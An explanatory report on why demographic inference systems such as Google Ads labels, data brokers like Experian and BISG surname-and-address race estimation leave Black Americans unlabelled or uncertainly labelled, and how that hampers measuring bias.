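# Why Demographic Inference Systems Leave Black Users Unlabelled, and What That Does to Measuring Bias

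## Inferred demographics and the "unknown" label

Demographic inference means guessing a person's age, gender, race or similar trait from other data instead of asking. Advertising platforms do it, as do data brokers, which gather personal records from many places and sell the resulting profiles. Researchers and regulators also use it to check whether a lender or a platform treats groups differently. When the data do not support a guess, or the guess is too unreliable to use, the system assigns no label for that trait, and the person is an unknown user.

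Much of the demand for demographic labels comes from advertisers. Google's *About demographic targeting*, a help page for advertisers, gives the example of a women-only fitness studio that would rather not show its ads to men. Advertisers also get reports that use the same labels to split an ad's appearances, cost and results by age band or gender.

Fairness checks need demographic labels because a disparity is a difference between groups in the rate of some outcome, such as getting a loan or seeing a job ad, and nobody can compute a group's rate without knowing who is in it. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, show this with a measure of wrongful flagging at LinkedIn, where they work. The measure divides the number of members in each racial group whom a model wrongly flagged by the total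 number of members in that group, so members with no recorded race are missing from both numbers.

### Where the labels come from

People supply some demographic labels themselves. When someone signs in to a Google account, Google may use the age and gender in their account settings, and some other sites, such as social networks, pass on what their members have shared. Other companies infer labels from profile information. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) reports that LinkedIn infers age from graduation dates and gender from first names, while Airbnb has human labellers judge a user's perceived race from name and photo.

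Browsing is a weaker clue. Google gives the example of Sarah, a keen gardener who visits many gardening sites with mostly female readers. When she has not signed in, Google may put her browser in the "female" category. A man with the same browsing habits could get the same label, because it is based on who else reads those sites. Google attaches the label to the browser, so the same person can be labelled on an old laptop but not on a new phone.

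Companies can also buy demographic labels from data brokers. *Algorithmic Exclusion* (Tucker, 2023) describes these brokers as large firms, often attached to credit bureaus, that pool data from across the economy and make predictions about individuals. When race is missing from the data, analysts often use surname and address as a proxy for it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses both to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial or ethnic group.

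### Google's labels

Google Ads has three gender labels: male, female and unknown. It sorts age into six bands, from 18–24 to 65 and over, plus "unknown". Parental status and, in some countries, household income also have an "unknown" label. Google defines the unknown category as people whose age, gender, parental status or household income it has not identified.

An advertiser chooses an audience by ticking and unticking these categories. "Unknown" is ticked by default, and Google advises leaving it ticked because excluding it may hide the ad from a substantial number of people. But an advertiser cannot select unknown users alone. In *Into the Unknown*, a study of a state agency's Google campaigns, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) had to target them together with users labelled male or users labelled female. Google has given no public reason for the restriction.

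Advertisers can therefore easily exclude unknown users but cannot target them. The Markup's *Google Has Been Allowing Advertisers to Exclude Nonbinary People* (2021) reported that, after the news outlet's questions, Google identified about 100 advertisers that had kept housing, credit or job ads from people of unknown gender, and promised to stop the practice. Google's *Restricted targeting in Personalized advertising* now bars advertisers from using age or gender to target housing, employment and consumer finance ads in the United States and Canada. Advertisers of most other things can still exclude unknown users.

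Google discloses the gap by listing "Unknown" as a selectable gender, though only in its own system. Microsoft Advertising also has an unknown category. Corpus and Koenecke add that LinkedIn and Amazon do not make missing labels explicit. An advertiser who reads on either platform that an audience was 55% male cannot tell how many people the platform failed to label, or how many labels it based on weak evidence.

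### How a person ends up unknown

The label "unknown" covers several different situations. In the simplest, someone runs a search in a new browser without logging in, so the system has no data from which to infer their demographics. Corpus and Koenecke suggest that this is more common on search engines than on social networks such as Meta's, where most people log in first. Similarly, if an iPhone user does not let Google's apps track activity elsewhere, Google does not use that activity to estimate the user's demographics inside those apps. Some websites that carry Google's ads also opt out of demographic targeting, so advertisers who want to appear there have to keep "unknown" ticked.

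In other cases the records exist but companies cannot link them. Tucker explains this in terms of the key, the piece of information by which a company recognises that two records belong to the same person. A supermarket has a good key in the number on its rewards card. Elsewhere companies rely on names, street addresses, email addresses and phone numbers, but people move, change email accounts and lose their numbers (almost 35 million US phone numbers pass to someone new each year). Suppose one file holds a woman's date of birth under an old address, and another holds this month's browsing under a new email address. A system that cannot link the two files has no birth date to attach to the browsing, so her age stays unknown.

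Users can also stay unlabelled because the system's prediction is too weak. Many systems compute a probability and assign a label only if it reaches a minimum, called a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 80%, a browser that the system rates 74% likely to belong to a woman stays "unknown", even though "female" is probably right. Google's help page doesn't mention a threshold for its labels. Meta has used a 50% threshold with BISG, according to Guidehouse, the firm that checked Meta's compliance with measures for the delivery of housing ads.

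Finally, a system may have no label for the answer that a person gave. The Markup found that Google offered four choices for gender in its account settings: male, female, "rather not say" and a text box for a custom gender. Google puts both people who decline to say and people who fill in the box into "unknown", so a nonbinary user who types in a gender has answered the question but is still unlabelled. The label is missing because of the person's gender, which makes this a clear case of data missing not at random, where the absence is related to the missing value or to the outcome even after accounting for everything observed.

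Advertisers get a single count of all users labelled "unknown". Corpus and Koenecke think that these are probably the users whose demographics Google predicts with less certainty, and they cite earlier research that links thin online records to low income. Their explanation is sensible but unconfirmed, because the label does not distinguish between an accountant who forgot to log in, a nonbinary student, and a family that shares one cheap phone.

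### Unknown gender is not unknown race

None of Google's demographic labels covers race. Google's *Personalized advertising* policy lists racial or ethnic origin, whether inferred or actual, among the sensitive information it restricts. So when a Black woman is counted as "unknown" in a Google Ads report, Google is missing her gender, age, income or parental status.

Uncertainty about whether someone is Black is a separate problem, as two invented users may help to show. Denise is Black and lives in one of the few states whose public voter files include race. She searches without logging in, and Google has no gender for her, but an auditor with the voter file knows her race. Marcus is also Black, and he signs in, so Google has his age and gender. But his state's voter file doesn't include race, and his surname and address are about as common among white people as among Black people. An auditor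 using BISG would estimate about a 50% chance that he is Black.

An ad aimed only at women will miss Denise. The risk for Marcus is that nobody will be able to tell whether Black users like him fare worse than white users. Evidence about one problem is not evidence about the other. If brokers hold fewer birth dates for Black voters, for example, that does not show how well BISG identifies Black people. The problems overlap in practice, because a researcher who wants to know whether Black users more often lack an age label needs a source of data on users' race.

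Data on users' race is hard to get because most US platforms do not ask for it when someone opens an account. Imana and colleagues give privacy and the potential misuse of the data as the reasons. In *Race Data Measurement and Meta's Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products*, Austin (2021) conceded for Meta that it lacked the data to understand fully whether people of different races had different experiences on its services. The following year, Meta announced a voluntary survey of Instagram users, run by the polling company YouGov. LinkedIn already had such a survey, and Badrinarayanan and colleagues put the share of US members with a self-reported race at about 6%. They also warn against treating those members as typical, since some kinds of people are more likely to answer than others. Lenders also face legal limits on collecting race data under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its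 Regulation B, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024).

### Coverage, accuracy, calibration and uncertainty

Suppose a broker receives a list of 100 people and returns a gender for 40 of them. Its coverage, the share of a group for whom it holds a record or gives a label, is 40%. If 30 of those 40 labels are right, its accuracy, the share of its labels that are correct, is 75%. Both figures are useful because the broker could raise its accuracy by labelling only the easy cases, and a customer who hears "75% accurate" may not realise that the broker labelled only 30 of the 100 people correctly.

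A system is well calibrated when its probabilities match the actual proportions. For example, if it gives each of 200 people a 70% chance of being a woman, about 140 of them should be women.

Predictive uncertainty is how far a prediction is from certain. In a mock table of BISG results, Badrinarayanan and colleagues give a person named Diaz in one California ZIP code an 81% chance of being Hispanic and a 13% chance of being white. That prediction is fairly certain, while a split of 48% Black and 46% white would be very uncertain.

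A well-calibrated system can still make uncertain predictions. If half of a website's visitors are women, a system that gives every visitor a 50% chance of being a woman is perfectly calibrated. But it is useless for labelling anyone, and any threshold above 50% would leave every visitor unknown.

Some uncertainty would shrink if the system had more data about the person. It might estimate a 55% chance that a browser's user is female after two page visits, and a 90% chance after a month of ordinary use. A missing birth date or a broken link between two files also causes this kind of uncertainty. Fixing these gaps is possible in principle, but it would reduce the person's privacy somewhat.

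Other uncertainty remains even when the record is complete, because the available clues do not distinguish the groups. Suppose that among people with a certain surname in a certain neighbourhood, half are Black and half are white. Confirming a person's surname and address leaves the probability that they are Black at 50%. A system that uses only those two clues cannot settle the matter for people like Marcus, even with a perfect record of both. Another kind of clue might change the probability, and one extension of BISG adds first names for this purpose.

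### Data deserts and algorithmic exclusion

A data desert is a group or place about which companies and governments collect far less usable data than about others. The term goes back to Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a policy research group. Castro (2014), in *The Rise of Data Poverty in America*, warned of a "data divide" between people whose data others collect and use and people whom they overlook. According to the USC Bedrosian Center's summary of that report, *Stranded in a Data Desert?*, Castro proposed "data desert" for areas where data about certain groups is not regularly collected. Castro was thinking of geography, and soon afterwards told Wolf in an interview, *Empowering Big Data To Empower Groups*, that the gaps might cluster into "areas of the country" without good data. A later essay, Castro's *Addressing Inequality and the 'Data Divide'*, broadened the definition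 to include data deserts that might follow demographic lines, with the shortage of health data about LGBT people as the example.

Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, took up the term "data desert" and asked what happens when a prediction system lacks data about someone. Tucker calls the result algorithmic exclusion, meaning that the system fails to return a prediction for that person. In the standard equation for prediction, Y = Xβ + ε, Y is the thing to predict, such as whether a borrower will repay. X is the data about this borrower, β is the set of weights that the system learned from other people, and ε is the error. Most research on algorithmic bias concerns problems with β, such as a hiring system that puts too much weight on a four-year degree. Algorithmic exclusion occurs when data is missing from X, as when a loan applicant has no credit history. Tucker (2025), in *Artificial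 intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, compares it to a satellite navigation system in a tunnel, which may have an excellent map but cannot locate the car.

The 2025 paper also extends the term "algorithmic exclusion" to any "failure or harm arising from insufficient input data", which would include systems that estimate the missing data and return a worse prediction. The narrower definition is better for measuring bias, because a person with the wrong label is still counted, though in the wrong group, while a person with no label is not counted at all. Not every unknown user is a case of algorithmic exclusion, since the data is not always missing. The nonbinary user who filled in Google's text box supplied the data. An auditor who has Marcus's surname and address has everything that BISG requires, but with a threshold of 80% Marcus's race would still come back unknown.

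## Why commercial records describe Black Americans less completely

A system fails to find an age or gender for someone like Denise when it holds little data about her, or when her data is split across files that nobody can link. There are good reasons to think both happen more often to Black Americans. The best direct evidence is that one data broker, Experian, failed to identify Black voters somewhat more often than white voters and got their ages wrong more often. Nobody seems to have measured whether Black users are over-represented among the people an advertising platform labels "unknown".

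### Wrong weights and missing inputs

In the equation Y = Xβ + ε, a biased model has errors in β, the weights it learned from other people. Algorithmic exclusion comes from a gap in X, the data about the person in question. Suppose a broker estimates a person's age as 20 plus the number of years since their first credit account, because most people open one at about 20. The number of years is X, and the rule that turns it into an age is β. If Black customers tend to open their first account at 26, the rule underestimates their age by about six years. The broker can correct that by studying more Black customers. But if a woman has never had a credit account, the broker has no number to put into the rule, and no improvement to the rule will produce her age.

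Gaps in training data are a problem with β, even though they involve missing data. Tucker gives the example of speech recognition, which can work badly for women and non-white speakers because developers trained it on too few of their voices. The system still receives the speaker's voice, so nothing is missing from X.

A company could fill a gap in X with an estimate, such as the average for similar people. Statisticians call this imputation. In the 2025 paper, Tucker objects that imputation works only if the company already knows something relevant about the person, and often it has no record of them. Many companies, including some that belong to credit bureaus, simply return no prediction.

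Outsiders may find missing data harder to detect than bias. Burnham points out in *How algorithmic data deserts exclude consumers* that people can audit and challenge a biased result, but someone who is excluded may never get a result. The problem is much easier to see inside the company because, as Tucker notes, an input is either there or not, so an analyst can count the missing ones.

### Thin records

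Tucker gives two reasons why disadvantaged people are more likely to have gaps in their data: sparse data and fragmented data. Data is sparse when people do fewer of the things that create records, such as paying online or carrying a phone with a large data allowance. Boston's Street Bump app, for example, used the sensors in residents' phones to detect potholes as they drove. Fewer people in poorer neighbourhoods had a smartphone with an unlimited data plan, so those neighbourhoods supplied less data and risked getting fewer repairs. The city eventually had its own staff collect the data. Office workers also create more records because they spend the day on a computer, while blue-collar workers more often face limits on using their phones.

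These examples are about income. The broadband and smartphone figures that Tucker takes from the 2023 census data also compare people by income and age, but not by race. Together, the examples and figures make it likely that poor people leave less complete records. Applying this to Black Americans also relies on their being poorer on average.

Credit bureaus routinely receive mortgage payments but not rent, and Black households are more likely than others to rent. In 2023, they occupied 8% of owner-occupied homes but 19% of rented ones, according to Tucker. A tenant can sometimes pay to have rent reported (one company charges $5 a month), but lenders do not have to consider it. So a tenant and a homeowner who have both paid on time for ten years can have very different credit files.

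Sparse data can also affect a whole group while a system is still learning. Tucker and Anja Lambrecht ran Google search ads on 865 combinations of first and last names typical of either Black or white Americans. The ads kept appearing for longer next to the Black names because Google's system shows a new ad freely until it has enough data to estimate how well the ad works, and it gathers this data more slowly for less common names. Tucker counts this as algorithmic exclusion, but it does not fit the narrower definition because the system lacked data about the ad rather than about a particular user.

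### Credit records

Credit files are one of the few kinds of commercial record with published coverage figures by race. In 2015 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated that about 15% of Black consumers were "credit invisible", meaning they had no credit record, compared with 9% of white consumers. Another 13% of Black consumers and 7% of white consumers had a record that a widely used model could not score, because it held too little information or was too old. The differences by income were larger. *Prepared remarks of CFPB Director Richard Cordray* puts the invisible share at almost 30% in low-income neighbourhoods and about 4% in higher-income ones.

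The bureau has since found that the data behind these estimates left out people whose records contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts (Kambara, 2025, *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*). The corrected estimate for all adults in 2010 is 5.8%, rather than 11.0%. By 2020 the share had fallen to 2.7%, or about 7 million people.

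Kambara does not give corrected figures by race, though the bureau intends to study differences between groups. Halving the old figures of 15% and 9% would be a mistake, because the omitted records may not be equally common among Black and white consumers.

The racial gap in who lacks a credit score is probably more reliable than the gap in who lacks a credit record, because the correction mostly moved people from having no record to having a record without a score. Together, these two groups made up 19.3% of adults in the original 2010 estimates and 18.5% in the corrected ones. In the 2015 report, they included about 28% of Black consumers and 16% of white consumers, and the correction may not change that difference much. These figures are for 2010, however, and the two groups' combined share of all adults had fallen to 12.5% by 2020.

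New estimates by race will also depend on a good count of the population. The bureau estimates the number of invisible adults by subtracting credit records from the Census Bureau's figure for all adults, so it misses anyone who is in neither. Tucker cites an analysis that found the 2020 census undercounted Black Americans by 3.3%. The bureau's 2020 estimate uses a different Census Bureau series, which may have a different error, but an undercount of 3.3% would be a serious problem for an estimate as small as 2.7%.

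### Files that do not link

Tucker's other cause, fragmented data, can affect even people who leave plenty of records. The details used to link one file to another, such as home addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, tend to work less well for poor people. The poorest families often move, sometimes into shelters or short-term housing. Economic instability may also make people more likely to lose a phone number. An email address from a free provider may be a nickname or a joke, whereas a work or university address usually contains its owner's name.

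Credit bureaus have the same trouble with their own files. Kambara describes "fragment files", which hold part of someone's credit history that the bureau has not matched to their main file. To avoid counting people twice, the CFPB discards records that disappear within the following four years because it suspects they were fragments.

There is less evidence that fragmentation varies by race. Tucker relies on researchers who studied discrimination in lending and mentioned at conferences that loans to Black borrowers had more misspellings and missing addresses, which made the records harder to merge. Tucker calls this anecdotal but suspects that it is true more widely, because people may take less care over the records of marginalised groups.

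### Early tests of data brokers

Brokers' labels can be poor for almost everyone. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) compared labels from late 2016 with what members of a survey panel in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand said about themselves. When a broker labelled a browser as a man's, it was right 42.3% of the time on average. Since about half of internet users are men, choosing browsers at random would have worked better. The best of the 14 brokers was right 62.7% of the time and the worst 25.7%.

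Age labels were somewhat more useful. On average, 25.7% of the browsers that brokers labelled 25–34 belonged to someone of that age, compared with about 18% of internet users. But for 18–24-year-olds, the brokers' labels were barely more accurate than chance.

Some of the errors probably came from shared devices. The male label was right 51.4% of the time in households without children, but 37.2% in households with them. Neumann and colleagues suggest that in larger households several people use the same computer, so a broker builds one profile from everyone's browsing.

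Tucker later used these tests to show how often brokers have no label. The panel had about 35,000 members, and 11 of the 14 brokers had a gender label for fewer than 2,000 of them. But these counts appear to include only the browsers labelled male, so the brokers' real coverage was higher. Even if it was twice as high, most brokers had no gender label for about nine in ten members.

In another audit from the same period, *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform*, Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) asked 183 American volunteers about the information brokers had supplied on them. At least 40% of it was not at all accurate.

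Neumann and colleagues had no data on race, so they could not determine whether Black people were missing or mislabelled more often. That would require a list of people whose race and age are already known.

### The Experian study

In *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński used North Carolina's public voter file, which lists the name, address, age and self-reported race of every registered voter. Until April 2021, marketers could upload names and addresses to an Experian website and buy further details about each person. The researchers used the site to buy birth years, which they could check against the voter file.

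The researchers chose 8,930 active voters at random from each of four groups: white, Black, Asian and Hispanic. Each age band had the same number of people from every group, so age could not explain any differences by race. They uploaded the voters' names and home addresses and paid $517.94 for the results.

Experian rated its confidence in each match and each age. The researchers counted a voter as matched only if Experian had identified the individual, not just the household or area. They counted an age as correct only if Experian labelled it exact and it was within a year of the age in the voter file. They then repeated the analysis with looser rules, accepting household and area matches, estimated ages, and errors of up to four years.

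| Group | No match | Matched, but no correct age | Correct age | No match (loosest rules) | Correct age (loosest rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18% | 17% | 64% | 9% | 78% |
| Black | 21% | 20% | 59% | 14% | 74% |
| Asian | 22% | 23% | 55% | 12% | 72% |
| Hispanic | 27% | 23% | 51% | 18% | 68% |

Under the strict rules, Experian covered 79% of Black voters and 82% of white voters. Among the people it matched, its accuracy was about 75% for Black voters and 79% for white voters. Together, these gaps mean Experian had the right age for about 590 of every 1,000 Black voters and 640 of every 1,000 white voters, a difference of five percentage points. Experian's results were worse for Hispanic and Asian voters than for Black voters.

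Some correct ages count as failures because Experian had marked them as estimates. If correct estimates are included, Experian had the right age for 68% of Black voters and 71% of white voters, and the gap shrinks to three points.

A company that used the loosest rules, which accept household and area matches, would cover more people of both races but widen the gap in coverage between them. These rules halve the share of white voters without a match, from 18% to 9%, but reduce the share of Black voters without one by only a third, from 21% to 14%.

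Whether Experian matched a voter depended more on age than on being Black or white. Among white voters, it matched about 65% of those aged 18 to 25 and nearly 90% of those around 40. Local poverty also mattered. Experian had the correct age for 67% of white voters in the least poor fifth of ZIP codes, but for only 45% of Hispanic voters in the poorest fifth.

To separate these factors, Kaplan and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate the risk that Experian would have no match or no correct age for someone, given their race, age, sex and the poverty rate in their ZIP code. For a white man of average age in a ZIP code with average poverty, the risk was 40%. For a Black man in the same position, the paper lists a "risk change" of +25.3%.

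The 25.3% is an increase in the odds, not in the risk. A risk of 40% means odds of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.667. Multiplying by 1.253 gives odds of 0.836, and 0.836/1.836 is a risk of about 45.5%. The estimated difference is therefore 5.5 percentage points. Misreading 25.3% as an increase in risk would make the difference look about twice as large, with the risk rising from 40% to 50%.

The same conversion gives a risk of about 55% for a Hispanic man and 51% for an Asian man. For a white man, the risk falls to 31% if he is 16 years older than average. It rises only to 42% if he is of average age but lives in a ZIP code with a poverty rate 7.3 percentage points above average.

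Even together, these factors only weakly predict which individuals Experian will get wrong or miss. Given one voter whom Experian had right and another whom it had wrong or missing, the model would assign the higher risk to the second voter about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### How far the Experian results apply

The study covers one product from one broker in one state. By law, Experian keeps its marketing data separate from the data it uses for credit, housing and employment decisions, so the results do not show that its credit reports have the same gaps. Everyone in the sample was registered to vote, and unregistered people may well appear in fewer commercial records.

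Other brokers may do better or worse. Kaplan and colleagues note that the earlier Facebook audit found that Experian's coverage was about average and that even the broker with the best coverage was more likely to miss young people and people in poorer areas. They also tried to study Equifax, but it did not give them access after they explained the study's purpose.

The researchers also had some evidence from Experian's mailing-list service, but removed it when Experian explained that the service counted households rather than individuals. The paper still suggests that the pattern probably holds across the country, though its remaining evidence comes only from North Carolina.

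Experian objected that voter records can be out of date. Kaplan and colleagues replied that errors in the voter file might make Experian look less accurate overall, but would not create differences between races. This is true only if the errors are equally common in each group. If Black voters move more often, the voter file will contain more old addresses for them, and Experian may fail to match them even when it has their current address. Kaplan and colleagues used only active registrations, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

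### Income, age, place or race?

Age does not explain the Experian gap, because the groups had matching ages. In ordinary use, though, age could widen the gap, because Experian has much worse coverage of young adults. If the Black people on a marketer's list are younger than the white people, more of them will be missing for that reason too.

Local poverty does not explain much of the gap either. Experian had no correct age for 41% of Black voters and 36% of white voters, so the odds of lacking a correct age were about 1.24 times as high for Black voters. After the regression controls for age, sex and local poverty, the ratio is 1.25.

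But a ZIP code's poverty rate is a weak measure of a particular family's income. A Black family and a white family in the same ZIP code may differ in earnings, savings and home ownership. The regression assigns both families the same poverty rate, so some of the difference it attributes to race may come from these other factors.

Later work suggests that the quality of brokers' records depends heavily on how well off people are. In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024) ran five field tests with 15 brokers. Brokers were more likely to have profiles of people with higher incomes or in affluent areas, and those profiles were more likely to be accurate. The researchers connect this to how much time people spend online and how many devices they own. In earlier slides with the same title, Neumann and Tucker reported more accurate profiles for homeowners and people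 with more education.

The evidence on race is less clear. Neumann and colleagues (2024) list race and ethnicity among the factors that often affect coverage and accuracy, but the effects vary by country and between online and offline data. This may also not be independent confirmation of the Experian study, because all three of that study's authors worked on the 2024 paper and the two may share some data.

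The same caution applies to MSI's *Data Deserts and Algorithmic Exclusion* (2023), a summary of a talk by Tucker. It reports more wrong and missing predictions for people of colour, particularly Hispanic and Asian people. The Experian data, which Tucker had already used in the paper on algorithmic exclusion, show the same pattern.

Switching brokers might add profiles for some people who are missing, but it would do little for accuracy. Neumann and colleagues found that differences between brokers explained almost none of the variation in accuracy, though they helped explain who had a profile. Paying more does not seem to improve accuracy either, since Tucker's team found no correlation between the price of the data and its accuracy, according to Klein in *MIT professor sheds light on how data deserts, inaccuracy, and inequality skew*.

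It is also unclear whether the main problem is sparse data or fragmented data. Tucker noticed that wealth, education and homeownership were more closely related to errors in demographic labels than to errors about people's interests. Tucker argued that if poorer people left too little data, brokers should also have had trouble guessing their interests, so broken links between files seemed the better explanation. The 2024 paper puts more emphasis on people's narrower digital footprints. Both could be true, since one failed link removes a larger share of the data on someone with few records.

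Kaplan and colleagues suspect that credit history is part of the explanation. Many brokers started out in credit scoring, and people without a credit history are less likely to appear in their databases. This would fit the low coverage of young adults and people in poor areas, as well as the CFPB's finding that Black and Hispanic consumers have thinner credit records.

Limited credit records cannot be the whole explanation, because they do not account for the results for Asian voters. Cordray described Asian consumers, like white consumers, as less likely to have limited credit records. Yet Experian had the right age for only 55% of Asian voters, a lower share than for Black voters. Misspelled names are another possible cause, and they could also affect Black voters.

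None of these explanations requires a broker to treat Black people differently on purpose, or even to know who is Black. If Black families are more likely to rent, for instance, they are also more likely to lack the records that come with a mortgage.

Some people choose to stay out of commercial records, such as those Tucker mentions who avoid credit cards and smartphones so as not to leave a trail. Being hard to find can also protect people from a hostile government. Tucker writes that some Romani and Sinti people survived the Nazis because their unusual naming practices and frequent moves made them difficult to identify. There is no evidence on how much of the gap between Black and white voters in Experian's records comes from deliberate avoidance.

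### Who is in the unknown category?

No published study appears to have measured the racial make-up of the unknown category on Google or any other advertising platform. A researcher would need to know each user's race and the label the platform gave them. Google has the labels, but race is not among its demographic categories. A researcher with a voter file knows people's race but sees only Google's totals, not its label for each person. The Experian study was possible because Experian sold data on individual people.

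Experian's results are a poor substitute for data on Google's labels, because Google gets its labels differently. Experian had to find each voter from a name and address. Google can use the age in someone's account settings, even if they have no credit history and move every year. But Google may not recognize a rich homeowner with a complete Experian record after they open a new browser.

If the gap were the same, 21% of Black users and 18% of other users would have no label. In a group of 1,000 users, 130 of whom are Black, about 27 of the 184 unlabelled users would then be Black, or 15%. With the wider gap from the loosest matching rules (14% and 9%), that share would be about 19%.

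In both cases Black users are over-represented in the unknown category, since they make up 13% of all users. An advertiser who excludes that category would lose a larger share of its Black audience than of its non-Black audience. But more than four in five unknown users would not be Black, so a researcher could not use the unknown label as a proxy for race.

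## Predicting race from surname and address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates a person's race from their surname and address. Its estimates for Black Americans are often uncertain because they share so many surnames with white Americans. The estimate then depends mainly on the address, which is weak evidence in a neighbourhood where both Black and white people live.

### How the CFPB calculates the probability

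Marc Elliott and colleagues introduced BISG in 2009 and tested it on members of health plans. The CFPB adopted it to look for discrimination in products such as car loans, where lenders generally may not ask about race. Meta and LinkedIn have also used versions of it. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the procedure in seven steps.

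The CFPB first removes punctuation and endings such as "Jr" from the surname. It then looks the name up in a Census Bureau list of every surname that at least 100 people had in the 2000 census. For a double surname like Smith-Jones, it looks up Smith and tries Jones only if Smith is not on the list. For each surname, the list gives the share of people in each of six groups: Hispanic, white, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial. Hispanic people of any race are counted only as Hispanic.

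The CFPB then tidies the address and geocodes it, which means using software to find its position on a map. If the software finds the exact building, the CFPB uses census counts for the surrounding block group, a small area within a neighbourhood. If it finds only the street or the ZIP code, the CFPB uses counts for the whole ZIP code. For each of the six groups, the CFPB then calculates what share of the group's adults nationwide live in that area.

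The last step combines the two clues with Bayes' theorem:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

Here r is a racial or ethnic group, s is the surname and g is the area. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group who live in the area. The sum runs over all six groups, so the six probabilities add up to 100%.

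BISG uses the share of all Black people who live in the area. An exact calculation would use the share of Black people named Jones who live there, but no public census table gives that figure. The substitution works only if surname and location are independent given race, meaning that a Black person named Jones is as likely to live in the area as any other Black person. The CFPB notes that the estimates would be less accurate if Black people named Jones were unusually likely to live in one neighbourhood.

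The CFPB has since updated the data but kept the formula. According to the page where it publishes its code, it moved to the 2010 surname list in April 2017 and to area counts from the 2020 census in April 2024.

### Smith in a mixed neighbourhood

In the 2000 census, 73.35% of people named Smith were white and 22.22% were Black. Suppose a Smith lives in an area with 500 Black adults, 500 white adults and nobody else. The CFPB's figures put about 27.5 million Black adults and 157.4 million white adults in the country. The area therefore contains 18.2 of every million Black adults, but only 3.18 of every million white adults. Multiplying the surname shares by these area figures gives:

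- Black: 22.22% × 18.2 = 4.04
- White: 73.35% × 3.18 = 2.33

The probability that this Smith is Black is 4.04 / (4.04 + 2.33), or about 63%.

Most Smiths are white because most Americans are white, but a Black person is about 1.7 times as likely as a white person to be named Smith. In an area with equal numbers of Black and white residents, the odds that a Smith is Black are therefore about 1.7 to 1.

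P(g | r) is the share of the group's members who live in the area, which is easy to confuse with the share of the area's residents who belong to the group. Using the second figure, 50% for both groups in this example, would give a probability of 23%, as if the address had made no difference.

The CFPB's example is a person named Smith who lives in California. The state is home to 6% of the country's Black adults, compared with 12% of all adults, so adding the state to the surname lowers the probability that this person is Black from 22% to 17%. In practice the CFPB uses much smaller areas. Their racial mix varies far more, so the address can change the result far more.

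### Surnames that Black and white Americans share

Only nine of the 1,000 most common surnames in the United States were held mostly by Black people, according to *Demographic Aspects of Surnames from Census 2000* by Word, Coleman and colleagues. Washington had the highest share of Black holders, at 90%, followed by Jefferson at 75%. Jackson's share was 53%. About 700,000 Black people had one of the nine surnames, slightly fewer than the number of Black people named Williams, a surname that was less than half Black.

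Many Hispanic and Asian surnames are much more distinctive. For each of the ten surnames most strongly associated with Hispanic people, at least 94% of the people with that name were Hispanic. The equivalent figure for Asian people was 95%. Some distinctive surnames are also very common. Garcia has been the sixth most common surname in the country since 2010, and 91% of people with that name identified as Hispanic in 2020, according to the Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026). By contrast, the five most common surnames in 2010 (Smith, Johnson, Williams, Brown and Jones) belonged mainly to white and Black people, according to the Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017).

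The overlap between Black and white surnames goes back to slavery, but historians quoted in ABC7 New York's *The 'blackest name' in America?* (2011), an article by Jesse Washington of the Associated Press, call it a myth that most enslaved people had their owner's surname. Many chose their own surnames, which owners often did not record. Some took the name of the plantation where they or their ancestors had worked. After the Civil War, a link to a powerful white family could also be useful to a freed person. Others chose a name for reasons nobody now knows, as Booker T. Washington did when a teacher asked for his full name. The chosen name was often one that white families already had.

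The table gives the probability that a person is Black, calculated in the same way as for Smith, in areas where all the other residents are white.

| Surname | Area 10% Black | Area 50% Black | Area 90% Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 16% | 63% | 94% |
| Washington | 91% | 99% | over 99% |

The area makes little difference to the estimate for someone named Washington, but it decides the result for someone named Smith. If Marcus's surname is Smith, he would have to live in an area that is about 37% Black and otherwise white for BISG to estimate a 50% chance that he is Black.

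The CFPB's test on mortgage applicants shows the same contrast for whole groups. The CFPB took 190,435 applications from 2011 and 2012 on which people had reported their race, and measured the correlation between each kind of prediction and the reported race, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Clues used | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
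| Surname only | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Address only | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Both (BISG) | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Of these groups, only Black applicants were easier to identify by address than by surname. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, adding the address to the surname barely helped. So BISG relies largely on residential segregation to identify Black people, and would become worse at identifying them if neighbourhoods became more mixed.

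BISG was also less certain about Black applicants. It gave 59% of them a probability of being Black between 10% and 90%, while 32% of Hispanic applicants and 28% of Asian applicants had a probability in that range for their own group. For 40% of Black applicants, the probability of being Black was below 50%, compared with 21% of Hispanic applicants and 18% of Asian applicants for their own groups.

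The CFPB emphasised a more favourable result. In a randomly chosen pair of one Black and one non-Black applicant, BISG gives the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black 95% of the time. This shows that BISG ranks applicants well, but an applicant can rank high without having a high probability. A Black applicant with a probability of 40% ranks above most white applicants, who usually score below 10%, but 40% is too low to label that applicant as Black with confidence.

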